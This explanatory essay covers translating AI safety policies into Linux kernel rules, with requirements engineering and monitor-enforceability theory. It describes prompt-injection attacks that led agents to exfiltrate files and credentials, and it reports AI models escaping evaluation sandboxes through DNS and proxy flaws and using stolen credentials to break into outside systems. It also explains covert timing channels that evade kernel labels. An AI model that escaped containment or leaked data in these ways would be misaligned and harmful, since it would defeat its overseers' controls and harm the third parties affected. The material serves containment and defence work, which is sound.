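# Translating AI safety policy into operating-system kernel rules

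## What policies say and what a kernel sees

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by using software tools to edit files, run programs and send network requests. The companies and projects that use agents set limits on them in ordinary language, much as they would for an employee, such as "customer data must not leave this machine". A computer's operating-system kernel can already enforce limits on programs, but it deals in concrete operations. When a process requests to open a particular file or connect to a particular address, the kernel allows or refuses the request. Translating AI safety policy into kernel rules means turning the written policy into a set of such refusals while preserving as much as possible of the policy intent, which is what the policy's writer wanted to require or prevent.

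### From a tool call down to the kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program must go through it to use files, devices, the network or other programs. A running program is called a process. A process can do any computation within its own memory without involving the kernel, but it must make a system call to use anything outside that memory. A system call is a request to the kernel, made up of a number that identifies the operation and a few arguments. On Linux, the focus of most of the work on agents, `openat` opens a file, `execve` starts a program, and `connect` links a socket (the kernel's object for one end of a network connection) to another machine.

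A language model by itself makes no system calls on the user's machine. It produces text, and a separate program, the harness, acts on that text. The harness runs the agent's loop, in which it sends the model the task and the history so far, receives a reply, carries out any tool calls (actions requested in the reply), and returns the results to the model.

Suppose the model makes a one-line tool call, such as `./build.sh`, to run a project's build script. The harness starts a shell process, which opens and reads the script. The first command in the script launches a compiler, which opens a few hundred source files and writes its output. The next command launches a package manager, which opens a socket, connects to a server, downloads a library and runs the library's own installation script. During the build, a configuration step also loads `.env`, the file in which many projects keep their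 passwords and keys. None of these steps appears in the tool call. The harness gets back the text that the programs printed and an exit code, which is zero if all went well.

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that captures an agent's exchanges with its model together with the system activity that follows from them. They told an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent read the system file `/etc/passwd` and sent it to an outside server, mistaking this for a build step. The tool captured 521 events between the first page request and the upload, then merged them into 37.

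### Why people want checks in the kernel

The simplest way to impose a policy is to tell the model. Many software projects do so in instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness passes to the model at the start of its work. But models follow instructions only probabilistically. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for enforcing agents' policies in the kernel, cites earlier studies for this. It says compliance can fail because of planning mistakes, side effects of tools and scripts, and prompt injection, where text that the agent reads carries instructions from an outsider, as the README did. Occasional lapses may be acceptable for a rule about code style, but not for one that protects passwords, because a leak can't be undone.

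A second option is a filter in the harness that inspects each tool call before carrying it out. Unlike the model, such a filter can be deterministic, always giving the same verdict on the same request. However, it checks only the request and cannot control what a tool does once it has started. *ActPlane* (Zheng et al.) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing `git commit` and runs it later. When the script runs, a filter that looks for `git commit` finds only the script's name. One could forbid the agent to run scripts, but then it could not build or test most software.

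The kernel has no such blind spot, because the script, the compiler and the package manager all have to make system calls, and the kernel tracks which process started which. This makes it the natural place for a reference monitor, a component that checks every relevant operation and that the program being checked cannot alter. A kernel check runs on every operation of the kind it covers, but it still has to determine which of them break the policy, using only the information the kernel has.

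### What the Linux facilities can test

Linux offers several ways to attach a check, and they differ in which facts they can use.

Seccomp is a system-call filter that a process installs on itself. The kernel then runs it on every later system call by that process and its children. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the system call's number, its arguments and some metadata. It can therefore forbid `connect` outright, but it cannot forbid opening `.env` specifically. A program that calls `openat` passes a pointer to the file's name in its own memory, and a seccomp filter may not follow pointers. This restriction is meant to prevent time-of-check-time-of-use attacks. If the filter looked up the name and approved it, the kernel would have to read the name again to open the file, and another thread of the same program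 could replace it between the two reads.

This restriction can force filters to block harmless calls. `clone3`, a call for creating processes, takes its options in a structure behind a pointer, so a filter cannot tell harmless options from dangerous ones. Container runtimes, which run software in isolated environments, therefore have to block the whole call, as *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock*, a proposed kernel change, points out. The Linux kernel documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and refers readers to other techniques for controlling the flow of information.

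One of those is the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework, which places its checks deeper in the kernel. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes its hooks as function calls at critical points in the kernel's code, where a security module can refuse an operation. One hook, `security_inode_permission()`, runs when a process accesses an inode, the kernel's own record of a file. The kernel has resolved the file's name by this point, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the text in the program's memory. The framework also adds fields to the kernel's records of processes, files and sockets, where a module can store its own labels. LSM forbids nothing unless a module supplies a policy.

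SELinux and AppArmor are two long-established modules. SELinux labels processes and files, and checks a policy to determine whether a process with one label may perform a given operation on an object with another. AppArmor uses a profile for each program, listing the file paths and other resources the program may use. In both cases an administrator normally writes the policy beforehand.

Landlock, a newer module, lets any process restrict itself without special privileges. Its children inherit the restrictions, and neither it nor they can lift them. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), dated October, lists four types of rule, which cover file hierarchies, network ports (for both TCP and UDP, the two main transport protocols), capabilities (the separate powers into which Linux divides an administrator's authority) and namespaces (which give a process its own view of part of the system). Landlock can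 also stop a process from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox or connecting to some of their local sockets. Not every machine will have all of these controls, because Salaün submitted the UDP rules only in June (Salaün, 2026, *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*) and the capability and namespace rules were still awaiting review in late July (Salaün, 2026, *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*).

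Two details of Landlock matter for agents. Its network rules specify ports but not hosts, so a process allowed to connect to port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic, can connect to that port on the company's own server or on anyone else's. For files, Salaün notes that the kernel checks permission to read and write when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write, and that the restrictions don't apply to files the process opened before it entered the sandbox.

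The last facility, eBPF, is more general. It lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. An automatic analysis, the eBPF verifier, first checks, among other things, that they will terminate and access only permitted memory. An eBPF program attached to an LSM hook can refuse an operation. It can also keep tables of earlier events, so its decision can depend on, for example, whether this process or the one that started it has opened `.env` in the last hour. Landlock's rules cannot express such a condition.

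### The semantic gap

These facilities can check which process is acting, which object it is acting on, and which operation it is performing. eBPF can also check which operations came earlier. None of them has a field for "customer data". The semantic gap is the difference between the concepts people use to state their intent and the objects and events the kernel can observe.

The phrase goes back to work on virtual machines in 2001. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own complete operating system, and a monitor underneath it can watch for intruders without having to trust that system. But the monitor works below the level at which files, users and processes exist. It can observe blocks moving to and from a disk and bytes changing in memory, but detecting a change to a particular file also requires information about how the operating system lays out its disk. This gap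 is wide, but engineering can close much of it. File systems have definite layouts, many systems share the same formats, and a monitor programmed with the format can rebuild the files from the blocks.

Research on agents has borrowed the phrase for a gap one level up. The kernel has the concepts that the virtual-machine monitor lacked, such as processes and files, but it has none for purpose, permission or task. In *AgentSight*, Zheng and colleagues apply the phrase to observation, since a system-call monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. *ActPlane*, which shares several authors with *AgentSight*, applies it to enforcement, where a loosely worded policy has to become a decision about particular commands and files.

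Translating policies into kernel rules is a harder kind of problem than decoding kernel data, because policies can depend on facts that the data doesn't contain. A file's name can be recovered from the disk with enough work, but a user's approval of an upload may be recorded only in a chat message, or not at all. Some of the missing information therefore has to come from a person or the agent, and either can be wrong.

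### Two small rules

Two rules will serve as test cases. Both come from the examples that Zheng and colleagues compiled in *ActPlane* for their study of instruction files in 64 software projects. Somewhat less than half of the policies in the study were of a kind that their system can enforce at kernel hooks.

The first is: "Data read from .env must not reach the network."

A person understands this rule at once, but almost every word in it is ambiguous. "Data" could mean the exact bytes of the file, or also an encoded copy, a password with its letters reversed, or the fact that the project uses a certain payment service. "Read" could mean reading by the agent alone, or by any program that it started. "Reach" might cover only a direct transmission, or also a case where one process copies the password into a log file and another uploads the log a day later. "The network" might or might not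 include a connection to a database on the same machine, or to the model's provider. In many set-ups the model runs on the provider's servers, so if the agent displays the file, the harness sends its contents out with the next message. The keys in `.env` are often there so that a program can send them to the service that they unlock, in which case the rule, taken literally, would stop the application from working.

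The kernel can record that a process opened `.env`, copied some bytes into memory and later wrote to a socket, but it does not track what happened to the bytes in between. A check that blocks every later transmission will stop harmless ones (false blocks), while one that blocks only outgoing traffic containing the exact password will let an encoded copy through (a missed violation).

The second rule is "Run the full test suite before committing." Committing means recording a change in the project's history, usually with the program `git`.

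The main unknown here is "full test suite", which does not exist as a kernel object. The kernel can observe the launch of `npm` with the argument `test`, but only someone who knows the project can tell whether this command runs all the tests or just the quick ones. "Run" does not strictly include "pass", though the rule's author surely meant it to. "Before" is loose as well, because an agent that runs the tests, rewrites ten files and then commits has technically followed the rule, even though the tests ran on the old code. "Committing" is also imprecise, since a merge also creates a commit, and programs other than `git` can create one too.

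Unlike the first rule, the second demands an action. A kernel check of the kind described here can only refuse operations, so it cannot make anyone run tests. To enforce the rule, we have to restate it as a prohibition on committing without an earlier successful test run. In that form it is a cross-event rule, like the `.env` rule, because the verdict on the present operation depends on earlier ones. This will matter a good deal for the choice of language and mechanism.

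A policy goes through several translations before a kernel can enforce it. An institution's commitment has to become a requirement that somebody could check, and that requirement has to become a written rule for a particular setting. A person or a language model then restates the written rule as a formal rule, with a defined meaning that a machine can evaluate, and fills in the commands, paths and permissions for the task. A compiler turns the formal rule into a kernel check. Verifiers can prove certain things about this check, such as that it is safe to load, but it takes tests to find out whether it stops what the rule's author wanted to stop.

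## From a safety commitment to a checkable requirement

Suppose an AI company promises that a model under evaluation will not affect outside systems. A kernel cannot enforce this promise as written, and nobody can even test it, because it does not specify the systems or the ways a model might affect them. Policy refinement turns such a goal into checkable requirements on particular parts of a system. Researchers in network management studied policy refinement long before AI agents existed, and software engineers developed a test for whether a refinement is good enough.

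### Refining a goal

Jonathan Moffett and Morris Sloman's *Policy Hierarchies for Distributed Systems Management* (1993) describes a hierarchy in which more specific policies spell out how to meet the general policy at the top. A policy is its maker's plan for reaching an objective, and it becomes the objective of whoever receives it, who then needs a plan to meet it. For example, a company's safety board might choose containment as its plan for avoiding harm. The infrastructure team receives containment as its objective and plans to disconnect the test machines from the internet, and a network engineer then has to work out how. Each level makes decisions that the level above left open, so the original intent can be lost at any of them.

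Moffett and Sloman also distinguished policies that require someone to act, such as the rule about running the tests, from policies that grant or withhold authority to act, such as the `.env` rule.

In *A Goal-based Approach to Policy Refinement* (2004), Bandara and colleagues automated part of the work. An engineer splits a goal into subgoals that together achieve it, and writes a formal description of the system that lists the available operations and what each one changes. A program then works backwards from a subgoal to a sequence of operations that would achieve it, and the engineer encodes that sequence as policies. For the subgoal "no open route during the test", the sequence might be to apply the network rules and then start the model. The program can use only what the description contains, so it can't plan to close the backup network if nobody has described it. In *Decomposition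 techniques for policy refinement* (2010), Craven, Lobo and colleagues still found few concrete approaches to automating refinement, and presented their own as initial steps.

### When the requirements are enough

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the test in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes, summarises their terms. The machine is the computer system that the developers will build, and the environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project. A requirement, R, states how people want the environment to be. A specification, S, states what the machine will do at its boundary with the environment. The argument also needs assumptions about the world, W, which have to hold whatever the machine does. The requirements are complete when

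W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. W and S must also be consistent, since anything at all follows from a contradiction. Zave, looking back on the work, writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing" that matters.

For the `.env` rule, R is that data read from the file do not reach the network. S might be a kernel check that refuses every network connection by a process that has opened `.env`, and by any process it starts afterwards. S ensures R only under further assumptions, including that opening the file is the only way to get its contents. On a developer's machine this is often false, because the shell has already loaded the passwords into environment variables, which are settings that every program started from that shell inherits. An agent started there can send out the passwords without opening the file, even though the kernel check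 works as written.

The same thing happens in ordinary engineering. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses satisfaction arguments, which are written-out reasoning from W and S to R, and the habit of questioning their assumptions. His example is a car's handbrake controller. Such a controller might release the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that only the driver's foot can speed it up. If the air conditioning can also speed it up, the car may roll away even though every part works.

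A program can sometimes prove that R follows from W and S, but someone has to check by observation whether W is true.

### Working through one commitment

The promise about outside systems first needs definitions. "Outside systems" can cover every machine, account and service that the evaluation team did not set up for the test. "Affect" is harder to define. Deleting a stranger's file clearly counts, but even requesting a web page adds a line to somebody's log, and some links cancel an order as soon as a program opens them. Nobody can check what each request does on a stranger's server, so a practical refinement replaces "no effect" with the stricter "no contact". R then requires that no data pass from any process inside the test environment to a machine outside it, from the start of the evaluation until the team destroys the environment. The requirement lasts until then because a process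 can outlive the task that started it.

The obvious way to meet R is to give the test machines no network route to the outside. The kernel then refuses connections to any address that is not on a short internal list. The team is assuming that somebody has found every route, including any second network interface for administration or link to the cloud provider's control system. If a test machine is virtual, the team is also assuming that the software separating it from its host has no exploitable flaw.

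Programs usually refer to servers by name, so the environment also needs a Domain Name System (DNS) server to turn those names into addresses. But a lookup is itself a message, and an ordinary DNS server forwards lookups it can't answer to other servers. The team therefore has to require that the environment's DNS server answer from a fixed table and forward nothing. A kernel rule on the test machine can restrict lookups to that server, but it can't inspect the server's settings, so the argument for the rule has to assume the settings are correct.

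Some evaluations need to fetch something from outside while they run, such as a software library that nobody has copied in. The team may then allow one exit through a proxy, a server that passes on approved requests. This weakens R, which must now permit contact with the approved destinations. The proxy must refuse requests to all other destinations. This setup assumes that the proxy's software can withstand attack by the model it restrains, and that everything a program can do at an approved destination is harmless.

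A model that finds a way out of its environment can do more if it also has credentials, since a valid key can turn a connection into control of somebody's account. The team should therefore require that the environment contain no credential that works anywhere else. This assumes that the team knows every place where credentials can be found, including configuration files, environment variables and the identity that a cloud provider gives each machine, and that nobody has used a production password for the test accounts.

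That leaves services that the test environment shares with the rest of the company, such as a library cache, a log collector or the server that scores the model's answers. The kernel rules have to allow connections to these services, so each one must accept only a fixed set of operations from the test machines and pass nothing on. Checks on the test machines don't cover what a service does with the data it receives, so its safe handling has to be assumed. If the scoring server runs the model's code on a machine with internet access, for example, the model has a way out.

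R follows only if all of these assumptions hold. Ten independent assumptions, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, would all hold about 90 per cent of the time. This is the reason for defence in depth, which means placing several barriers in a row so that the goal survives if one fails. It works only to the extent that the barriers rest on different assumptions. For example, two firewalls that rely on the same name server will both fail if that server fails.

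### The failures of 2026

Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a nearly pure case of a false assumption. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine behind a proxy that passed traffic only to approved domains. These included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because the product can't function without it. An outside party then reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files through this API to an attacker's account. The proxy let the traffic through because its destination was on the approved list.

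Every configured rule had worked, but the rules rested on a false assumption that data sent to an approved domain would stay with the user and the company. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function reachable there. Its engineers added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the machine's own session token. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer. A kernel rule that filters by address could not have helped, because the stolen files and the legitimate traffic went to the same destination.

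The incident at OpenAI on 20 September matches the name-lookup requirement in the worked example. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, a model in training got past the network isolation through a flaw in the DNS configuration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the agent queried a public chatbot. That query hardly matters if the goal is "no effect", but it is a plain breach if the goal is "no contact".

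Whether a rule or an assumption failed here depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine. For the kernel on a training machine, the name server is part of the world, and W contained a false statement about it. For the team that runs the whole cluster, the name server is part of the machine, and its settings should have been part of S. One team often assumes something that another team is required to ensure, and if nobody writes it down as an assumption or a requirement, nobody is responsible for checking it.

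The worst breach came in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The commitment in the worked example rules out this outcome. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, attributes the escape to an unknown flaw in the proxy that served as the only approved exit. If so, the team wrongly assumed that the proxy could withstand the model. The article also mentions stolen credentials, which let the agents move further after escaping.

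OpenAI has since relied more on monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July activity with its new monitors in place. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because the engineers knew what they were looking for. The September incident tested the monitors live. They flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

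However, monitoring cannot ensure "no contact", because the alert comes after contact has happened. It can support the weaker requirement that contact be short. OpenAI has also built a control that, according to ITHome, stops further model output within 35 seconds of a stop command. In September, most of the delay would have come before anyone could give that command.

### What companies now ask of containment

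After the incidents, OpenAI began to ask for the kind of argument that W, S and R describe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This amounts to a satisfaction argument with the evidence attached. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

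The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the measures on containment and monitoring. Developers should:

- attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and outer network boundary, using models from the training runs
- attack every service the model could touch, such as an internet cache
- store transcripts where nobody can alter them
- pause a run automatically when a serious alert comes in.

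An auditor could check whether a team had followed these guidelines. But they are mostly instructions for testing and monitoring a boundary, and they don't specify what the boundary must stop. The item about services is the most useful for refinement because it covers the part of W that people are most likely to forget. Thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that implementing them fully would be far better than current practice.

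In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had decided to train frontier models with no live internet access. It restricts the model's privileges with sandboxes, isolates the work in virtual machines and disconnects the whole cluster at the network boundary.

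Anyone inside the environment can test the requirement "no live internet access" by trying to reach the internet. The requirement also leaves fewer assumptions, because there are no approved outside destinations to trust. The assumptions about shared services remain, since an offline model still needs local copies of what it would otherwise download. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it has its strongest models keep trying to break out of the sandbox.

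The requirement also applies to only one stage of a model's life. Once OpenAI's employees use a model for their own work, they can give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome. The company then depends more on the model's training and on monitoring. The same commitment to avoid harm translates into quite different rules at each stage.

Anthropic's article describes designs already in use and doesn't set obligations, but it comes much closer to kernel rules. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before each write, command or network access. Users approved roughly 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. The company then added an operating-system sandbox that allows reads, allows writes inside the project folder and denies network access by default,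 which cut the number of requests by 84 per cent. Cowork is stricter, because its virtual machine contains only the folders the user has selected and the user's credentials stay outside it.

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read the `.env` file and relies on the network block to stop the contents from leaving. Cowork needs no `.env` rule where the secret is absent, but the agent could still reach a `.env` file inside a selected folder.

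Anthropic has evidence for preferring limits on the environment to limits on the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with an instruction to send out cloud credentials, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences depend on users wanting what they type, but the employee did not want to send out the credentials.

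Regulation applies mainly after a model is deployed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, the TFAIA. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A model still in training or early evaluation appears to fall outside these processes. OpenAI contains such a model under rules that it wrote for itself and can change. A common standard may follow, since thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for AI safety by early 2027.

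### What an auditor would need

An auditor who finds a rule on a test machine has to trace it back to a commitment. A record for one rule might read: "This rule refuses name lookups except to the environment's own server. It serves the requirement that no data leave during evaluation. It assumes that the server forwards nothing. The network team tests this assumption hourly by looking up an outside name from inside the environment." An engineer who changes the name server can then see which commitment depends on it. The auditor would also need proof that the documented rule was in force on the machine during the run.

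Some of this evidence could come from logs. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. Each decision produces a tamper-evident receipt that links the action, its context, the verdict and the outcome. Errico proposes four places to run the check, including an eBPF program in the kernel.

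Such receipts would let an auditor reconstruct what a system allowed and why, but not whether the policy was adequate. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions have steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Strong isolation can also remove evidence. Cowork's virtual machine kept out customers' own security software, and for now their administrators have to collect event logs afterwards.

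Outsiders usually have even less information. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. In his blog post, he praises Anthropic's article of the same title, *How we contain Claude across products*, as an exception.

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, is one attempt to make sandboxes comparable. According to TechRadar, it divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score for strength.

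| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No restriction |
| 1 | The sandboxed program's own cooperation | A proxy setting that the program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure | A proxy that is the only way out |
| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once applied | Landlock, seccomp |
| 4 | The absence of the resource from the sandbox | No network device |

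A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how finely each layer can set its limits. The taxonomy also sets minimum scores for addressing threats. For instance, a sandbox counts as addressing data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The project has scored 26 products and provides a program for testing a real sandbox, but nearly all of its scores so far come from reading documentation.

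The chief executive of Coder tried to score OpenAI's July evaluation environment from public statements and mostly could not. OpenAI had described the isolation of the running code only as "highly isolated" and had not publicly described file access or resource limits. The network layer appeared to score a 2, and it had failed.

A more basic limit of the scale is that it grades the mechanism but not the assumptions behind it. Before the fix, Cowork kept files behind a virtual machine, sent traffic through a proxy and left the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. It would probably have scored at least 2 on all three layers and so passed the test for data theft, but an attacker could still get files out. Similarly, a Landlock rule that allows connections to port 443 earns a 3 because it is kernel-enforced and irreversible, regardless of who owns the server at the other end.

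## Which requirements a kernel can enforce

Once a team has refined a commitment into requirements, it has to find out which of them a kernel check can enforce. Some requirements can't be enforced by any monitor that works by watching a program run, however much the monitor can observe. Others depend on facts the kernel doesn't have, such as whether a user agreed to an upload. A kernel check could enforce those if somebody supplied the facts to the kernel.

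### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system checks belong to this class. Such a monitor has information about the steps the program has taken so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done with different input.

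A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. First, the policy must accept or reject each run of the program on its own, because the monitor observes only one run. Second, if the policy rejects a finite run, it must also reject every continuation of that run. The monitor can't allow a violation on the assumption that the program will correct it later, because the program might stop first. Third, the policy must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act.

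Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which in this literature means policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens". Write P(σ) for "the run σ satisfies the policy". Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ⪯ σ : ∀τ ⪰ σ′ : ¬P(τ)

In words, every run that breaks the policy has a finite beginning σ′ such that every run τ starting with σ′ also breaks the policy. The monitor must stop the program just before it completes such a beginning.

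Schneider's example policy forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no permitted transition for sending, so the monitor halts a program that tries to send. Read most literally, the `.env` rule is the same policy with `.env` in place of the file and a network connection in place of the message.

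"Every incident is eventually reported" is a different case. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong database on Monday and has reported nothing by Friday. It hasn't yet broken the policy, because it might still report on Saturday. No finite beginning settles the matter, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it should step in. This is a liveness property, one that any finite run σ can still be extended to satisfy:

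∀σ : ∃τ ⪰ σ : P(τ)

Halting the agent would only make things worse, since a halted agent never reports anything.

Schneider shows that a monitor cannot enforce a deadline, because it can stop the program but cannot stop time from passing. This holds even though a requirement such as "Every incident is reported within an hour" is a safety property, since a violation is certain once an hour has passed without a report. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. A kernel can refuse to launch a program, for example, but it can only observe that a test run failed. To enforce a policy, the monitor needs a preventable action at or before each violation.

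A monitor can limit how many operations an agent carries out between an incident and its report. If the limit is 100, the monitor can refuse the 101st. A gate, such as a rule against deploying any software while an incident is unreported, is more useful in practice. Both rules are weaker than a requirement to report incidents, because an agent that does nothing complies with them. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

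Forbidding additional runs never violates a safety property, so a check can be stricter than the policy it enforces. For example, the containment team replaced "no effect on outside systems" with "no contact". Several monitors running side by side also enforce all of their policies together. But a check stricter than its policy can block operations that the policy allows. A check that refuses every operation enforces every safety property that a monitor can enforce, but it leaves the agent unable to work.

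### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than stop a program can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes edit automata, which can suppress a program's action or insert one on its behalf. An edit automaton can report success to the program while holding its actions back, then carry them out if they turn out to form a permitted sequence. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

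Their example is a policy that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit entry. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this, for the same reason as with the incident report. An edit automaton holds back all the program's actions until the program writes the entry, then releases the whole sequence. If the program never writes the entry, none of its actions take effect, and a run with no actions satisfies the policy.

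Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for any "infinite renewal" property, provided that a program that does nothing complies and the monitor can decide whether a finite run complies. Under such a property, an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties. They exclude others, such as a policy that a program using more than one resource must eventually release every resource it acquires. Such a program may always hold one resource while releasing another, so there may never be a moment when it holds none.

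The method also fails if an action must leave the machine to be useful. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether it should have sent the email. Similarly, a monitor can hold a coding agent's changes to project files in a private copy until the tests pass, but it can't hold back a request to a web server, because the agent needs the response to continue. A monitor is also limited in which actions it can insert. Without the team's signing key, for example, it can't file a signed incident report for the agent.

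An ordinary kernel check either permits an operation or returns an error, after which the program may continue. It cannot hold an action back for a later decision or insert a new action. According to Schneider, giving a monitor the option to notify the program instead of halting it does not let it enforce any additional policies. Kernel checks of the kind described so far can therefore enforce no policies beyond safety properties. Holding actions back requires additional machinery around the agent, such as a virtual machine whose changes an operator can discard.

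Ligatti and colleagues also judge monitors by their soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if every run it lets through complies with the policy, so missing a violation makes it unsound. It is transparent if it leaves the effects of runs that already comply unchanged, which a false block fails to do.

### Information flow and the comparison of runs

A stricter reading of the `.env` rule forbids any information about the passwords from reaching the network in any form. An observer cannot tell whether a run breaks this stricter rule by examining that run alone.

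Suppose two programs each read a password from `.env` and then send one word to an outside server. The first always sends "ready", which reveals nothing about the password. The second sends "ready" if the password begins with the letter A and "busy" otherwise, which reveals whether it begins with A. If the password does begin with A, both programs make exactly the same system calls. A monitor can't tell them apart from those calls, because the programs differ only in what they would have sent if the password began with another letter.

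Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such policies. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is the whole set of runs that it can produce. Their formula for one version of strict information flow, known as observational determinism, says that for every two runs t and t′ of the system,

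t[0] =L t′[0] ⇒ t ≈L t′

If two runs look the same at the start to an outsider who can't see the secret (=L), they must keep looking the same to that outsider (≈L). Changing the password in `.env`, for example, must not change the network traffic.

An agent would fail this test whether or not it leaked the password, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its traffic differs from run to run even when the password stays the same. The same work also formalises generalised noninterference, which is meant for such systems. It requires that for any two runs, the system could also have produced a third with the secret inputs of one and the public behaviour of the other. The outsider then can't rule out any secret from the traffic.

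Forbidding some of a system's runs can make it violate a hyperproperty, which can't happen with a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are always possible. If a stricter check forbids the runs in which the system picks 0 or 1 directly, the system always outputs the secret and violates the policy.

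Requirements other than secrecy can also depend on comparing runs. Examples are that a model behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, and that no more than one run in a thousand leak data. An auditor can test such requirements over many runs, but a kernel check cannot enforce them on the current run.

In practice, a kernel can protect secrets by enforcing a different policy that a monitor can handle. Usually, this means labeling every process and file that information from `.env` may have reached, so that the kernel can refuse network access to anything labeled. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a policy that implies the absence of flow but isn't equivalent to it. The label policy is stricter than necessary because it also stops the harmless program that always sends "ready".

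In a real kernel, labels can be too lax as well. They can guarantee that information hasn't flowed only if they cover every channel it can travel through, but a kernel tracks only the operations at its hooks. For example, a process that has read the password can keep the processor busy for a second to signal a one, or leave it idle for a second to signal a zero. Another process can time its own work, recover the bits and send them out without ever acquiring a label. Although the label policy blocks some innocent programs and misses some leaks, it is still a great improvement on checking each connection in isolation. Its laxity may hardly matter for accidental leaks, where nobody builds a timing channel.

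### What the kernel cannot observe

A kernel may fail to enforce even an ordinary safety property if it can't recognise the events the property mentions. The two-state monitor above works only if its test for "send" is true whenever the program sends something. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send messages, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the policy's author has to find them all. The name lookup in OpenAI's September incident was one of these. Schneider also observes that policies written in terms of files, processes and other operating-system concepts are coarse and often only approximate what the author wanted.

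The kernel lacks information about what data means, whether an action was approved, and what the action is for. For example, when a process writes to an encrypted connection, the kernel's network hooks expose the destination and the amount of data, but not whether the data is a customer list or a weather query.

AARM, Errico's specification for checking agents' actions, gives an example that depends on approval and purpose. An agent is about to delete some database records. If the user has asked it to "clean up my test data", the deletion is the task itself, but otherwise it may be a disaster. In both cases, the kernel receives the same bytes going to the same database.

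Unlike the limits of principle, these limits can be lifted with more information. If somebody specifies in advance which folder holds customer records, the kernel can treat "customer data" as a set of files. The best figures on how often such information is needed come from software projects.

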